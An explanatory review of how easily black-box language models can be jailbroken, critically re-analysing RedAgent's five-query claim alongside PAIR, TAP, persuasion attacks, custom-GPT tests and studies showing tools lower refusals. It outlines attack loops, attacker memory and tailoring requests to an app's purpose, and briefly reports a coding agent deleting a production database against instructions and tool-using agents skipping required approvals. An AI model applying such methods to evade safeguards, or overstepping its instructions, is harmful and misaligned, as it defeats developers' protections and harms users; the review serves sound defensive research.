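# Whether black-box language models can be jailbroken in a handful of queries, and what that implies for layered defence

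## What does it mean to jailbreak a black-box model, and what counts as a query?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. The companies that run the best-known models train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with a nerve agent or malware, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the help anyway. Published findings on how hard jailbreaks are to find differ widely. In *RedAgent*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported an automated attacker that could jailbreak most models within five queries, where a query is one input to the target system and its response. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran 1,500 attacks against leading models and found no reusable jailbreak in two of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These results can both be right, because Xu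 and colleagues counted single harmful answers while Timm and colleagues counted attacks that work across a whole field of harm, and the models had changed a good deal in between.

### The path of a request

The model is only one part of what a user reaches through a chat window. The application's developer can also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's first message. A maths tutor's system prompt, for example, might tell the model to stick to mathematics. Developers often put safety rules there too. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the rule is a request and nothing guarantees that the model will follow it. In one of Baracaldo's examples, a coding agent deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing.

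Next the request meets an input filter. This is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that gives the text a score between 0 and 1 for how harmful it looks and blocks anything above a set threshold. A request that gets through reaches the main model, whose refusal training may lead it to decline. If the model answers, an output filter scores the answer in the same way before the user sees it. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, put the arrangement into notation. Let f_in(q) be the input filter's score for a query q, f_out(r) the output filter's score for the model's response r, and t_in and t_out the two thresholds. The user receives r only if

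f_in(q) < t_in and f_out(r) < t_out,

and otherwise gets an empty reply. Refusal training does not appear in the formula because it works inside the model, by changing what r is.

Deployed systems are more complicated. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a first classifier that uses little compute screens exchanges, and those it flags go to a stronger second classifier rather than being refused immediately. The system also uses probes, which are small classifiers that work on the main model's internal signals. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Some safeguards act only after the exchange is over. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists offline detection and the disruption of malicious users alongside refusals and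 classifiers, and the company makes its Astra model stricter for accounts that it rates as higher risk. This kind of account review cannot undo an answer already given, but it can change how the system responds to the next query.

Each of these safeguards is a layer, and defence in depth means using several layers so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to harm. McKenzie and colleagues take the phrase from safety-critical engineering, citing McGuiness (2001). They also use Reason's (1990) "Swiss cheese" image, in which each layer is a slice with holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up.

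### What a black-box attacker sees

An attacker with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs, but cannot see the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or its internal signals. Any customer of a commercial chatbot has this kind of access.

Such an attacker still learns something from a refusal, if only that this wording failed. Often the attacker can also work out which layer stopped it, as McKenzie and colleagues noted in 2025 of users of Claude Opus 4's programming interface. Some providers also reveal the probabilities behind each word of the answer, or offer a moderation filter that anyone can query on its own. A provider could return the same message for every block to hide its source, but then legitimate users would not find out why their request failed either. Anthropic chose to notify Fable 5's users of a block. Attackers can use all of this information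 in adaptive attacks, which change in response to what the target does.

Asking the same question again counts as a second query, and so does sending a follow-up message in the same conversation. Repeating a question can help an attacker because models choose their words partly at random, so a request that was refused once may be answered the next time. Timm and colleagues allowed scripted follow-ups within one attack, so each of their attempts can take more than one query. Xu and colleagues used mainly single exchanges.

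Only messages that reach the target model count as queries. RedAgent runs on four language models that profile the target, plan, write attacks and grade the results, and it keeps a memory of what worked in earlier trials. A limit of five queries per harmful goal therefore does not cover the attacker's computing or what the attacker learned on previous goals.

### One harmful answer, or a reusable key

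Getting one harmful answer out of a model is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak, a reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's plain-language summary, compares a universal jailbreak to a key, in contrast to a lucky one-off. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the 72 harmful goals in their test set for a domain such as biology or cyberattacks. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, speaking for the UK AI Security Institute's testers, said the difference matters in practice because a sizeable harmful project takes many exchanges with the model, so the attacker needs a method that repeatedly produces accurate answers.

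Testers have jailbroken Fable 5 on individual requests, but have not reported a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues looked for one in July 2026 and found none. A month earlier, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests from ten categories; both models resisted most attacks, but some succeeded. SC Media reported that a public bug bounty on Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts, which produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked on specific tasks. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, and that universal ones will probably be found eventually.

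Jailbreaks vary in severity. Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only unlocks requests within that margin, and narrow if it unlocks one specific harmful behaviour. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When the US government learned of this, it put export controls on the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from all users for nearly three weeks. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could do the same things, and classed the jailbreak as minor. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic had already rejected a hacker's jailbreak claim when the model launched, arguing that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give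 meaningful help. Anthropic is an interested party in both disputes, and the industry had no agreed standard for settling them.

Reusable attacks also make it necessary to separate the queries or money needed to find a jailbreak from what it takes to apply it afterwards. Anthropic's draft severity scale has one axis for how easily an attacker can obtain the technique and another for how much effort a working attack takes from there. If a jailbreak takes 5,000 queries to find and one to use, the attacker averages 51 queries per harmful request over 100 requests and 1.5 over 10,000. Somebody who copies the jailbreak from a forum needs one query per request.

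"Five queries" is hard to interpret without knowing what the figure covers. RedAgent's figure is the number of queries needed for each new goal, including most of the search. FAR.AI's leaderboard prices cover only the search, and estimate what someone with FAR.AI's own toolkit would spend to find one universal jailbreak.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent. All k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success within k attempts is

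1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a safeguard stops four out of five attempts (p = 0.2) and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries five times has a 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, chance of getting through at least once. A 90% chance within five attempts requires a p of only 0.37, and even p = 0.01 gives a 99% chance within 500 attempts.

Measured success tends to climb more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of an older Anthropic model against prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. One attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, which by the formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The security firm Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63% respectively.

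The most likely reason is that p varies between goals. Davies reported that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm, because the developer had focused its defences on a narrow set of requests. Averaging p over such different goals is misleading. If p is 0.4 for half the goals and 0 for the rest, the average is still 0.2, but five attempts succeed on 46% of the goals, instead of the 67% expected if p were 0.2 for every goal. More attempts can't raise the success rate above 50%, because half the goals can't be achieved at all.

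Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the general case. They went back to data from repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful prompts and found that each prompt, taken by itself, behaved as the formula predicts, with the chance of total failure shrinking exponentially. The average over prompts did not. For most of the models it followed

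−log(average success rate) ≈ a·k^(−b),

where a and b are constants for the model in question. This is a power law, and it approaches full success far more slowly. They proved that, for large k, such a law appears when the density of prompts with success probability p behaves like p^(b−1) close to zero, which in plain terms means that there are enough very hard prompts to hold the average down after the easy ones have fallen. One small model, Llama 3 8B, had no such tail of hard prompts, and its average rose faster than any power law.

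Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the exact law, finding that the exponent drifts as attempts mount up, but agrees that goals differ widely. Biroli adds a second source of variation, the wording. Some rewordings of a goal come much closer to success than others, and repeats of one wording share its difficulty. With N wordings and M repeats of each, the chance of success on one goal becomes

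1 − [average over wordings of (1 − p)^M]^N,

and a hundred repeats of a single bad wording are therefore a long way from a hundred independent attempts. The experiments behind this used open models of modest size, and most of them added noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which a black-box attacker cannot do. The structure probably carries over to commercial systems better than the fitted numbers do.

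Adaptive attackers violate the independence assumption in the other direction. If each refusal improves the next attempt, p rises, which is why Biroli leaves such attacks out of the model. Defenders can also react, for instance by closing the account. The formula is a baseline, and real attacks can do better or worse than it predicts.

### How testers judge success

Every success rate depends on judging which answers are harmful enough to count. Human experts are slow, so most large studies use a grading model, and the careful ones check it against human judgements. Timm and colleagues ran three automated graders on each answer: one for compliance, one for relevance to the attacker's goal, and one for how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer had to pass all three. On 600 responses that people had also labelled, the graders' verdicts matched the human ones 89% of the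 time. The graders wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so the study's counts are more likely too low than too high.

A false-pass rate of 2.3% is more worrying than it sounds when an attack makes repeated attempts. Suppose a model never gives way and an attack stops at the first answer the grader passes. If the grader's errors were independent, the attack would record a false success 11% of the time within five attempts and 90% of the time within a hundred. The true inflation should be smaller, because real errors cluster and graders rarely pass a flat refusal. The 75% threshold prevents most of this inflation in Timm and colleagues' results. A study that counts single answers lacks that safeguard, so it is reassuring that *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* had a panel of three judge models vote again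 on every apparent success.

The tone of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is harmful, because an answer can open with "Sure" and contain nothing usable, or open with an apology and then provide what the attacker asked for. The FAR.AI labellers were instructed to ignore both kinds of opening. McKenzie and colleagues count only answers that their grader scores as maximally harmful, and they judge each one against the attacker's original request, since a reworded request can drift until the model is answering a different question.

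An answer can also be specific and on topic but wrong. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this by making models refuse questions with known answers, including mathematics problems, then jailbreaking the models and marking their answers. Some jailbreaks cut the model's usefulness by as much as 91%, and there was no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy. This was a good reason to discount high success rates in 2025, but it is a weaker one now because Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that the loss disappears as models become more capable, according to Timm and colleagues' summary.

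A jailbreak is less useful to an attacker when its answers are unreliable. Anthropic rates a jailbreak as less severe if only some of its outputs work and only an expert can tell which ones, because the attacker then needs the expertise that the model was supposed to supply.

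## Where does the claim of five queries come from, and what did the experiment show?

The five-query figure comes from a small series of automated attackers that researchers built in 2023 and 2024. The best-known automatic method before them, GCG, needed a model's weights and about 256,000 queries for each harmful goal. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could succeed with a few dozen queries and no weights by using one language model to attack another and revise its attempts.

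### From PAIR to RedAgent

Their method, PAIR, runs as a loop. An attacker model writes a prompt aimed at a harmful goal, the target answers, and a judge model decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacker model uses its previous prompt, the answer and the verdict to write a new prompt. Only the attacker model keeps this history, and the target receives each prompt in a new conversation. Chao and colleagues found that many short searches worked better than a few long ones, so PAIR runs 30 loops per goal and stops each after three tries, for a maximum of 90 queries. Against Vicuna, a small open model, the average search took 34 seconds and cost about three cents.

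The "twenty queries" in the paper's title fits one of its two test sets better than the other. On 50 goals from AdvBench, a public collection, successful attacks averaged fewer than twenty queries for five of the seven target models. On the 100 goals of a newer set, JailbreakBench, the averages for successful attacks ranged from 10 to 56, and only two were under twenty. PAIR also often failed. On JailbreakBench, it succeeded on 48% of the goals against GPT-4, 4% against Meta's Llama 2, and 3% and 0% against two early Claude models.

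*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, an attacker that writes several variants at each step where PAIR writes one. An evaluator model prunes the unpromising variants before they reach the target, which saves queries by moving work onto the attacker's own models. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of goals with 28.8 queries, while PAIR managed 60% with 37.7. TAP's success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48% without branching. With branching but no pruning, it succeeded almost as often as the full version but sent nearly twice as many queries.

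In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) changed how the requests were worded rather than the search method. They trained a model to rephrase harmful requests using ordinary human persuasion techniques catalogued from social science. This method, PAP, succeeded on more than 92% of goals within ten trials on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Developers have since replaced every model in these three studies, so the success rates don't describe current models.

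RedAgent, which Xu and colleagues posted in July 2024, keeps PAIR's loop and adds a planner and a memory. The planner picks an approach for the goal, the attacker model writes the prompt, and the evaluator scores the answer from 1 to 5 against OpenAI's usage policy and notes what went wrong. The planner then decides whether to resend the same prompt, reword it or try another approach. The planner and attacker ran on GPT-3.5, a cheap model even then, and the evaluator ran on GPT-4.

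The memory is the larger departure from PAIR, which starts every goal from nothing. RedAgent saves each success, labelled with the goal, its category and the approach that worked, and its planner uses these records for the next goal. Xu and colleagues stocked the memory at the start with approaches that they and their models had extracted from published research and from jailbreaks circulating online.

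### The test on six models

Xu and colleagues took 50 harmful goals from two public datasets, sorted them into 14 categories, and tested RedAgent on six models. Two of the models, Vicuna and Llama 2, have public weights, which RedAgent did not use. The other four were commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For comparison, the researchers also ran PAIR, TAP, PAP and GPTFuzzer, which mutates jailbreak templates written by people. All the methods used GPT-3.5 as the attacker model and shared one evaluator, and the researchers then checked the results by hand.

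RedAgent is designed to tailor its goals to the target, but the goals in this experiment were fixed, so Xu and colleagues switched that part off. They used it only in their separate test on custom applications, where the average was about two queries.

The success rates and the averages in the third and fifth columns of the table below come from the paper. The fourth column is a recalculation that counts each failed goal as 40 queries, for reasons explained later.

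| Target | RedAgent's success rate | Average queries, as reported | Queries per success, counting failures | Lowest average among rivals (success rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 100% | 2.68 | 2.7 | GPTFuzzer, 1.2 (100%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 92% | 6.89 | 10.4 | TAP, 13.25 (48%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 96% | 5.73 | 7.4 | PAP, 9.1 (58%) |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 3.76 | 3.8 | PAP, 5.63 (92%) |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 3.76 | 3.8 | PAP, 2.1 (96%) |
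| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 9.54 | 23.6 | PAP, 11.75 (16%) |

Xu and colleagues' headline claim is that RedAgent can jailbreak most black-box models "within just five queries". The average number of queries is under five for only three of the six models, and for only two of the four commercial ones. They also base the claim on a graph of cumulative success, on which, they write, most of the models pass 90% by the fifth query. The graph supports the claim better than the averages do, because a few difficult goals can pull an average above five even when nearly all the others take only a few queries.

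Still, the 90% figure can't be right for Claude, where RedAgent succeeded on only 74% of the goals with its full budget. It can't be right for Llama 2 either. RedAgent's 46 successes there took about 317 queries in total. If 45 of them had taken five queries or fewer, they would account for at most 225, and the remaining success would have taken more than 90, far beyond the budget. So the claim is true of at most four of the six models. Claude was also the only one of the six that was new when the paper came out, as Anthropic had released that version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month earlier.

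Xu and colleagues also describe RedAgent as twice as efficient as earlier methods, and say its rivals had success rates below 70% within five queries. That is plainly wrong for Vicuna, where GPTFuzzer succeeded on all 50 goals with an average of 1.2 queries. GPTFuzzer and PAP also needed fewer queries on average than RedAgent on Gemini Pro. Xu and colleagues reasonably attribute GPTFuzzer's results to its well-known templates, which worked immediately on models whose developers hadn't yet trained against them. On Claude, GPTFuzzer failed on every goal.

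The numbers are also less precise than they look. With 50 goals, a measured success rate of 74% is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 84%. The paper reports a 96% success rate with 5.73 queries for GPT-3.5, but 92% with 4.65 queries in a later test using RedAgent's default settings. The entries for GPT-4 and Gemini Pro are identical to the second decimal, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

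### The failures missing from the average

Xu and colleagues define their measure as the average number of queries needed to get a jailbroken answer from the target. A failed goal has no such number, so the average of 9.54 for a model that resisted a quarter of the goals appears to cover only the successful attacks. They enter "N/A" for GPTFuzzer's complete failure on Claude, although the attack must have used queries.

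The decimals confirm that the averages leave out failures. An average over all 50 goals would be a multiple of 0.02, so its second decimal would be even, but GPT-3.5's 5.73 and Llama 2's 6.89 both end in an odd digit. Averages over successes alone do match, since 275 queries over 48 successes gives 5.73 and 317 over 46 gives 6.89.

For Claude the omission matters a lot. RedAgent's 37 successes took about 353 queries. It failed on 13 goals, and if each failure used the full budget of 40, they took another 520. That makes 873 queries for 37 harmful answers, or

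(353 + 13 × 40) / 37 ≈ 24 queries per success,

about two and a half times the reported figure. RedAgent's planner ends a goal early only when it has succeeded, so charging the full budget for a failure is a fair assumption. An attacker can't tell in advance which goals will fail, and has to pay for those attempts as well.

Xu and colleagues give the query budget inconsistently, as 60 in their description of the experiment and as 40 in the results. If each failure counts as 60 queries, the Claude figure rises to about 31. The three models with perfect scores are unaffected because they have no failures to count. Across all six models, RedAgent succeeded on 281 of 300 goals, and counting each failure as 40 queries raises its average from 5.2 to 7.9 queries per success. "Under ten" would have been a sound summary of the whole experiment, but not of the Claude result.

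Papers in this literature commonly average queries over successful attacks only, which can put targets in the wrong order. In tests by Chao and colleagues, PAIR succeeded on only 3 of 100 goals against an early Claude model and on 48 against GPT-4. Counting every failure as PAIR's maximum of 90 queries, each success took about 2,900 queries on Claude and about 120 on GPT-4. But the reported averages, which Chao and colleagues openly state cover only successes, are 13.7 queries for Claude and 23.7 for GPT-4, making Claude look easier to jailbreak.

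It also helps to explain why published figures for a single method disagree. For PAIR on GPT-4, Chao and colleagues report 16.6 queries and Mehrotra and colleagues report 37.7, though the success rates are nearly the same (62% and 60%) and both teams used a 50-goal subset of AdvBench. Mehrotra and colleagues count the queries sent per goal, which would include the failures.

Leaving out the queries spent on failed attempts makes RedAgent look worse against its rivals, because they failed much more often. On Claude, the same correction of 40 queries per failure raises PAIR to 82 queries per success, TAP to 155 and PAP to 222, compared with 24 for RedAgent. On Gemini Pro, it raises PAP from 2.1 to 3.8, level with RedAgent. The claim of doubled efficiency therefore overstates RedAgent's advantage on the easy models and understates it on the hard ones. That advantage came from succeeding on goals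 where the other methods ran out of their query budget.

### How earlier goals pay for later ones

Much of that advantage came from the memory. Xu and colleagues reran the attack on GPT-3.5 with different limits on how many records RedAgent could keep. It succeeded on 60% of goals with no records and 92% with 25. The reported average, which excludes failures, fell only from 6.05 queries to 4.65. If each failure is counted as 40 queries, the total number of queries per success fell from about 33 to about 8.

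A limit of 50 records had the lowest reported average, 3.53 queries, but the success rate fell to 72%, and the corrected figure is about 19 queries per success. The setting with the best reported average therefore needs more than twice as many queries per harmful answer as the 25-record version. Xu and colleagues suggest that so many records overload the planner, which has to read them all.

In another test, they removed the labels that let the planner match a new goal to similar old ones. Success stayed at 92%, but the average number of queries almost doubled, from 4.65 to 9. This is more direct evidence that queries made for one goal reduced the number needed for later goals.

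This is fair, because a real attacker would learn in the same way, but it changes what "five queries" measures. The figure is the average number of queries needed to get another harmful answer when someone is working through a list of 50 and began with a library of other people's jailbreaks. A person who wants one answer and starts with nothing is closer to the no-memory case.

*Effective and Efficient Jailbreaks of Black-Box LLMs with Cross-Behavior Attacks* (Gohil, 2025) makes this reuse its main idea. The attack picks at random from the goals it has not yet achieved and favours prompts that have already worked on other goals. Gohil reports up to 94% fewer queries than earlier methods and, with the same number of queries, four times their success rate. Unlike RedAgent, the attack needs no language model to write its variations, so a better prompt-writing model can't explain the savings.

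Memory doesn't always help, however. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) reports that an attacker that looked up raw records of similar past cases scored 37.5 on a harm scale, while one of its own attack tools scored 67.9 when used alone. General lessons drawn from past attempts raised the score to 74.3.

### How hard the test was

The 50 goals vary widely in seriousness because their 14 categories follow OpenAI's usage policies, which cover malware and physical harm but also financial advice, legal opinions, health consultations and political lobbying. Giving someone personal financial advice may break the policy, but it hardly helps a criminal. Goals like these probably lower the average number of queries, but they can't explain the success rates on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, which were jailbroken on all 50 goals, including malware.

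Earlier results help show how lenient the test was. In Chao and colleagues' experiments, PAIR jailbroke Llama 2 for 4% of the goals on one set and 10% on the other. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, it succeeded on 46% against the same 7-billion-parameter model. Xu and colleagues allowed fewer queries than the 90 Chao and colleagues had allowed on the harder set, and used GPT-3.5 to write the attacks, the weakest of the three attacker models Chao and colleagues had tried. Against Vicuna, PAIR had succeeded on 69% of goals with GPT-3.5 and 88% with Mixtral, an open model. Chao and colleagues attributed this partly to GPT-3.5's safety training, which makes it less likely to write attacks.

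The later test must have been easier in some way, perhaps in its goals, system prompt or grading. Chao and colleagues gave Llama 2 its default system prompt, which tells the model at some length to avoid harmful content. They also compared six automated judges with a panel of three experts. The judge that agreed with the panel most often, a version of GPT-4, still passed 16% of the answers that the experts had rejected. They chose a stricter judge that wrongly passed 7%, even though it would miss about half of the real jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues used a later version of GPT-4, and their manual check should have caught most false successes. Even so, RedAgent's 92% on Llama 2 is out of line with other results. A year later, Gohil used a different set of 400 goals and called 37% on the same model notably high.

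The weak attacker model also makes it harder to compare RedAgent with rival methods. Every method used the same one, which is fair in one sense, but Xu and colleagues designed RedAgent to work with GPT-3.5, while PAIR's designers had recommended a different model. The experiment therefore does not show how RedAgent would compare with PAIR at its best.

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. In a later, retitled version of their paper, Xu and colleagues restate the five-query claim in nearly the same words and raise the number of vulnerabilities found in custom applications from 60 to 600, but they are still reporting on their own system. An exact repeat would now be of limited use because the targets are obsolete and Xu and colleagues reported the flaws they found to OpenAI and Meta.

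### Few-query claims since RedAgent

Later papers make similar claims about newer models. *MetaCipher* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports success on more than 60% of goals within ten queries, using the hardest public test sets and commercial models of 2025. The query count excludes some small-scale trials that primed the attacker beforehand. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) reports 71% success at the first attempt and 96.5% within five against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a later model than the Claude that resisted RedAgent.

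An attempt in that study is a whole conversation, though, so five attempts can take many more than five queries. The attacker was also trained with reinforcement learning before the test, and the figure does not include that training. If the attempts had been independent, a 71% success rate on the first would have risen to 99.8% after five, so here too a few goals were harder to achieve than the rest.

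Papers also differ in what they count as a query. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) sets a query budget for each goal and counts each call to the model as one query, even if the call carries several turns of conversation. *RedEvoAgent* counts the attacker's calls to its attack tools. Against an AI agent running the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.5, it succeeded on 93% of the cases in one benchmark, with 1.8 tool calls per case. It averaged 20.8 on a scale of harmfulness in a second benchmark, with the same model and 2.4 calls per case. The two scores measure different things, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the choice of goals can matter more than the number of tries.

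Two papers from the second half of 2026 report lower success rates on newer models. Both concern prompt injection, so they are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. *Conartist* (2026) allowed at most three attempts per goal against agents that operate a computer, and succeeded 21% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 17% on Claude Haiku 5.5. The best earlier methods reached about 7% and 6% under the same limit.

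Baseline results in *Agent Against Agent* (2026) suggest that the older attackers PAIR and TAP work less well against newer models. Against GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, PAIR succeeded 24% of the time and TAP 40%. Against GPT-5 nano, from 2025, they succeeded 1% and 8% of the time. Chen and colleagues likewise describe TAP and GCG as much weaker against modern models, and attribute this to frequent safety updates. But the new attacker introduced in *Agent Against Agent* still succeeded against GPT-5 nano 53% of the time, on a different set of tasks.

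## How much does it help an attacker to know the application's purpose and system prompt?

RedAgent needed the fewest queries against custom applications. It jailbroke 60 apps from OpenAI's store with an average of fewer than two queries each, about half as many as it needed against GPT-4 itself. Xu and colleagues attribute this to RedAgent finding out what each application was for and tailoring the attack to it. They may well be right, but the experiment can't confirm it because the harmful goals changed along with the targets.

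### Requests that look like ordinary work

Companies train a model to refuse harmful requests before they know what jobs other developers will give it. A system prompt can turn the same model into a maths tutor, a scriptwriter or a coding assistant, and refusal training can't cover every role. Normal requests also differ by role. A violent scene is a routine request in a scriptwriting app but would be an odd one for a maths tutor. An attacker who knows the role can choose a harmful request that resembles the ones the application usually gets.

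Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a custom maths application. It refused a generic jailbreak for instructions on making an illegal drug, but complied when the attack hid the same goal inside the kind of task the application was built for. This is the closest thing in their paper to a controlled comparison, because only the attack changed. But it is a single example, chosen to explain their method, and models' answers are partly random, so one refusal and one success are weak evidence.

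RedAgent first profiles the application by querying it repeatedly until the responses show its purpose and functions, such as whether it only writes text or can also use outside tools. It then generates a harmful goal to suit that profile. The profile describes what the application does but doesn't contain the wording of the system prompt, which is harder to obtain. Much of the profile is already public, since the store lists each app's title and category.

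### The test on 60 applications

RedAgent succeeded on all 60 of its targets, which were popular custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that outside developers adapt with their own instructions, files and tools).

| Category | Average queries | Example of a harmful goal |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 1.2 | Malware that deletes files |
| Writing | 1.3 | A novel with details of bomb-making |
| Lifestyle | 1.5 | A diet plan based on extreme fasting |
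| Education | 1.8 | Mathematical proofs that encourage suicide |
| Research | 2.2 | Sensitive data from a research database |
| Productivity | 2.6 | A gory video script |

These averages can't include the profiling. RedAgent has to ask an application at least one question before it has a goal, so a count that included profiling would be at least two, but four of the six averages are lower. If the categories were equal in size, the overall average was about 1.8, and one profiling question per application would raise it to 2.8. However, an attacker has to profile each application only once, so the extra queries hardly matter to someone who wants many harmful answers from the same one.

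The goals make the result look stronger than it is. RedAgent generated them after learning what each application was good at, and some are mild. Many legitimate films contain gory scenes, and a fasting plan is bad advice rather than a dangerous capability. Malware is more serious, and RedAgent obtained it from ten coding assistants. RedAgent's planner can also revise a goal during an attack if the attempt starts to drift from it, which would make no sense in a test with a fixed list of goals.

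### Easier targets, easier goals or a better-informed attacker

Three things could explain why the applications were jailbroken faster than GPT-4. Customising a model may weaken its refusals, the goals may have been easier, or the profile may have helped the attacker. Only the last concerns the value of knowing an application's purpose. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it tested the general models on a fixed list of goals.

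A controlled comparison would use one model version, one list of goals, one attacker with the same stored memory, one query budget and one grader. The attacker would target the bare model and the same model inside an application, each with and without the profile. Comparing the bare model with the application would show the effect of customisation, and adding or removing the profile would show how much it helps the attacker. A further run with goals fitted to the application would show how much easier those goals are to achieve.

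A later study suggests that attackers didn't need much context to jailbreak custom GPTs. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, collected data on 14,904 of these apps and, judging by their counts for each category, attacked about 4,600. They sent each one the same prepared prompts, with no profiling, and 91% wrote a phishing email and 69% wrote malicious code. With success rates that high, an adaptive attacker could do very well without context.

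The same study offers some evidence, though, that an attack works better when the request suits the app's purpose. The malware prompt worked on 88% of programming apps but only 39% of image-making apps, where a request for code is strange. But the image apps may also have failed to write code for reasons unrelated to safety.

Ogundoyin and colleagues also sent their prompts to eight of OpenAI's own models. These models resisted most of the prompts, and the researchers concluded that custom apps are more vulnerable. Unlike Xu and colleagues' comparison, this one used the same attacks throughout. But most of the eight models were newer than those underlying the apps, which the apps' own replies identified as GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. ChatGPT-4, the closest match among the eight, refused the phishing request that nearly all the apps accepted. However, a well-known jailbreak called DEN succeeded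 against ChatGPT-4, while 94% of the apps resisted it. Customisation may therefore weaken some refusals and strengthen others.

The developer's instructions probably account for some of this variation. Among the apps that reported their underlying model, those that resisted all seven of the study's attacks reported the same two models as those that resisted none. This evidence depends on the apps identifying their models correctly, and such self-reports are often unreliable. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of 41 commercial models named the wrong company as their developer.

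### What tools change

Xu and colleagues also conclude that applications with outside data or tools are more vulnerable than general models, but their experiment doesn't establish this either. They didn't compare applications that have tools with similar ones that lack them, and their comparison with general models again varies both the target and the goal. Better-controlled studies from 2026 do suggest that tools make applications more vulnerable.

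*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on the same harmful requests, changing the setting one step at a time. In plain conversation, the models refused between 73% and nearly 100% of the requests. A system prompt that told the model to act as an agent, without giving it any tools, made little difference. Refusals dropped once the model could see the relevant tools, even when its instructions told it to reply in ordinary prose. They dropped further when the instructions told it to use the tools.

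Refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points from the first setting to the last. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of the requests in the first and 10% in the last. Part of the gap could come from the measurement, because a grading model judged the plain conversations, while the researchers counted calls to the relevant functions once the model had tools.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, ran a similar comparison on five open models, using requests from finance, healthcare, education and law. They looked only at harmful requests that a model had refused in chat. When the model had tools, 10% to 52% of those requests led to an unsafe action, such as retrieving protected data or skipping a required approval. The requests with tools also named the tool to use, so the wording differed slightly as well as the setting.

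Explicit safety reminders in the system prompt lowered the rate of unsafe actions in all five models, but by very different amounts. The rate fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, from 63% to 39% for Qwen3 14B, and only from 25% to 23% for Mistral 7B. A system prompt that encouraged tool use nearly doubled Mistral's rate, from 25% to 49%.

Both studies used open models of at most 70 billion parameters, and plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks. They show that tools make refusal less likely, but don't show how many queries an attacker would save. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found the same effect on refusal in models that handle images, including proprietary ones. Showing the model the original request and image again just before its final answer recovered some of the lost refusals, so one cause may be that the harmful request gets buried under tool results.

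### The same models behind different front ends

An agent's front end is the software that assembles the text a model sees and carries out the actions it chooses. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, tested three front ends, each with the same five Chinese models. Another AI agent attacked them by sending tasks meant to get a malicious program installed. Across 300 attacks per front end, the models refused 69% of the time with Hermes, 46% with Claude Code and 35% with OpenClaw.

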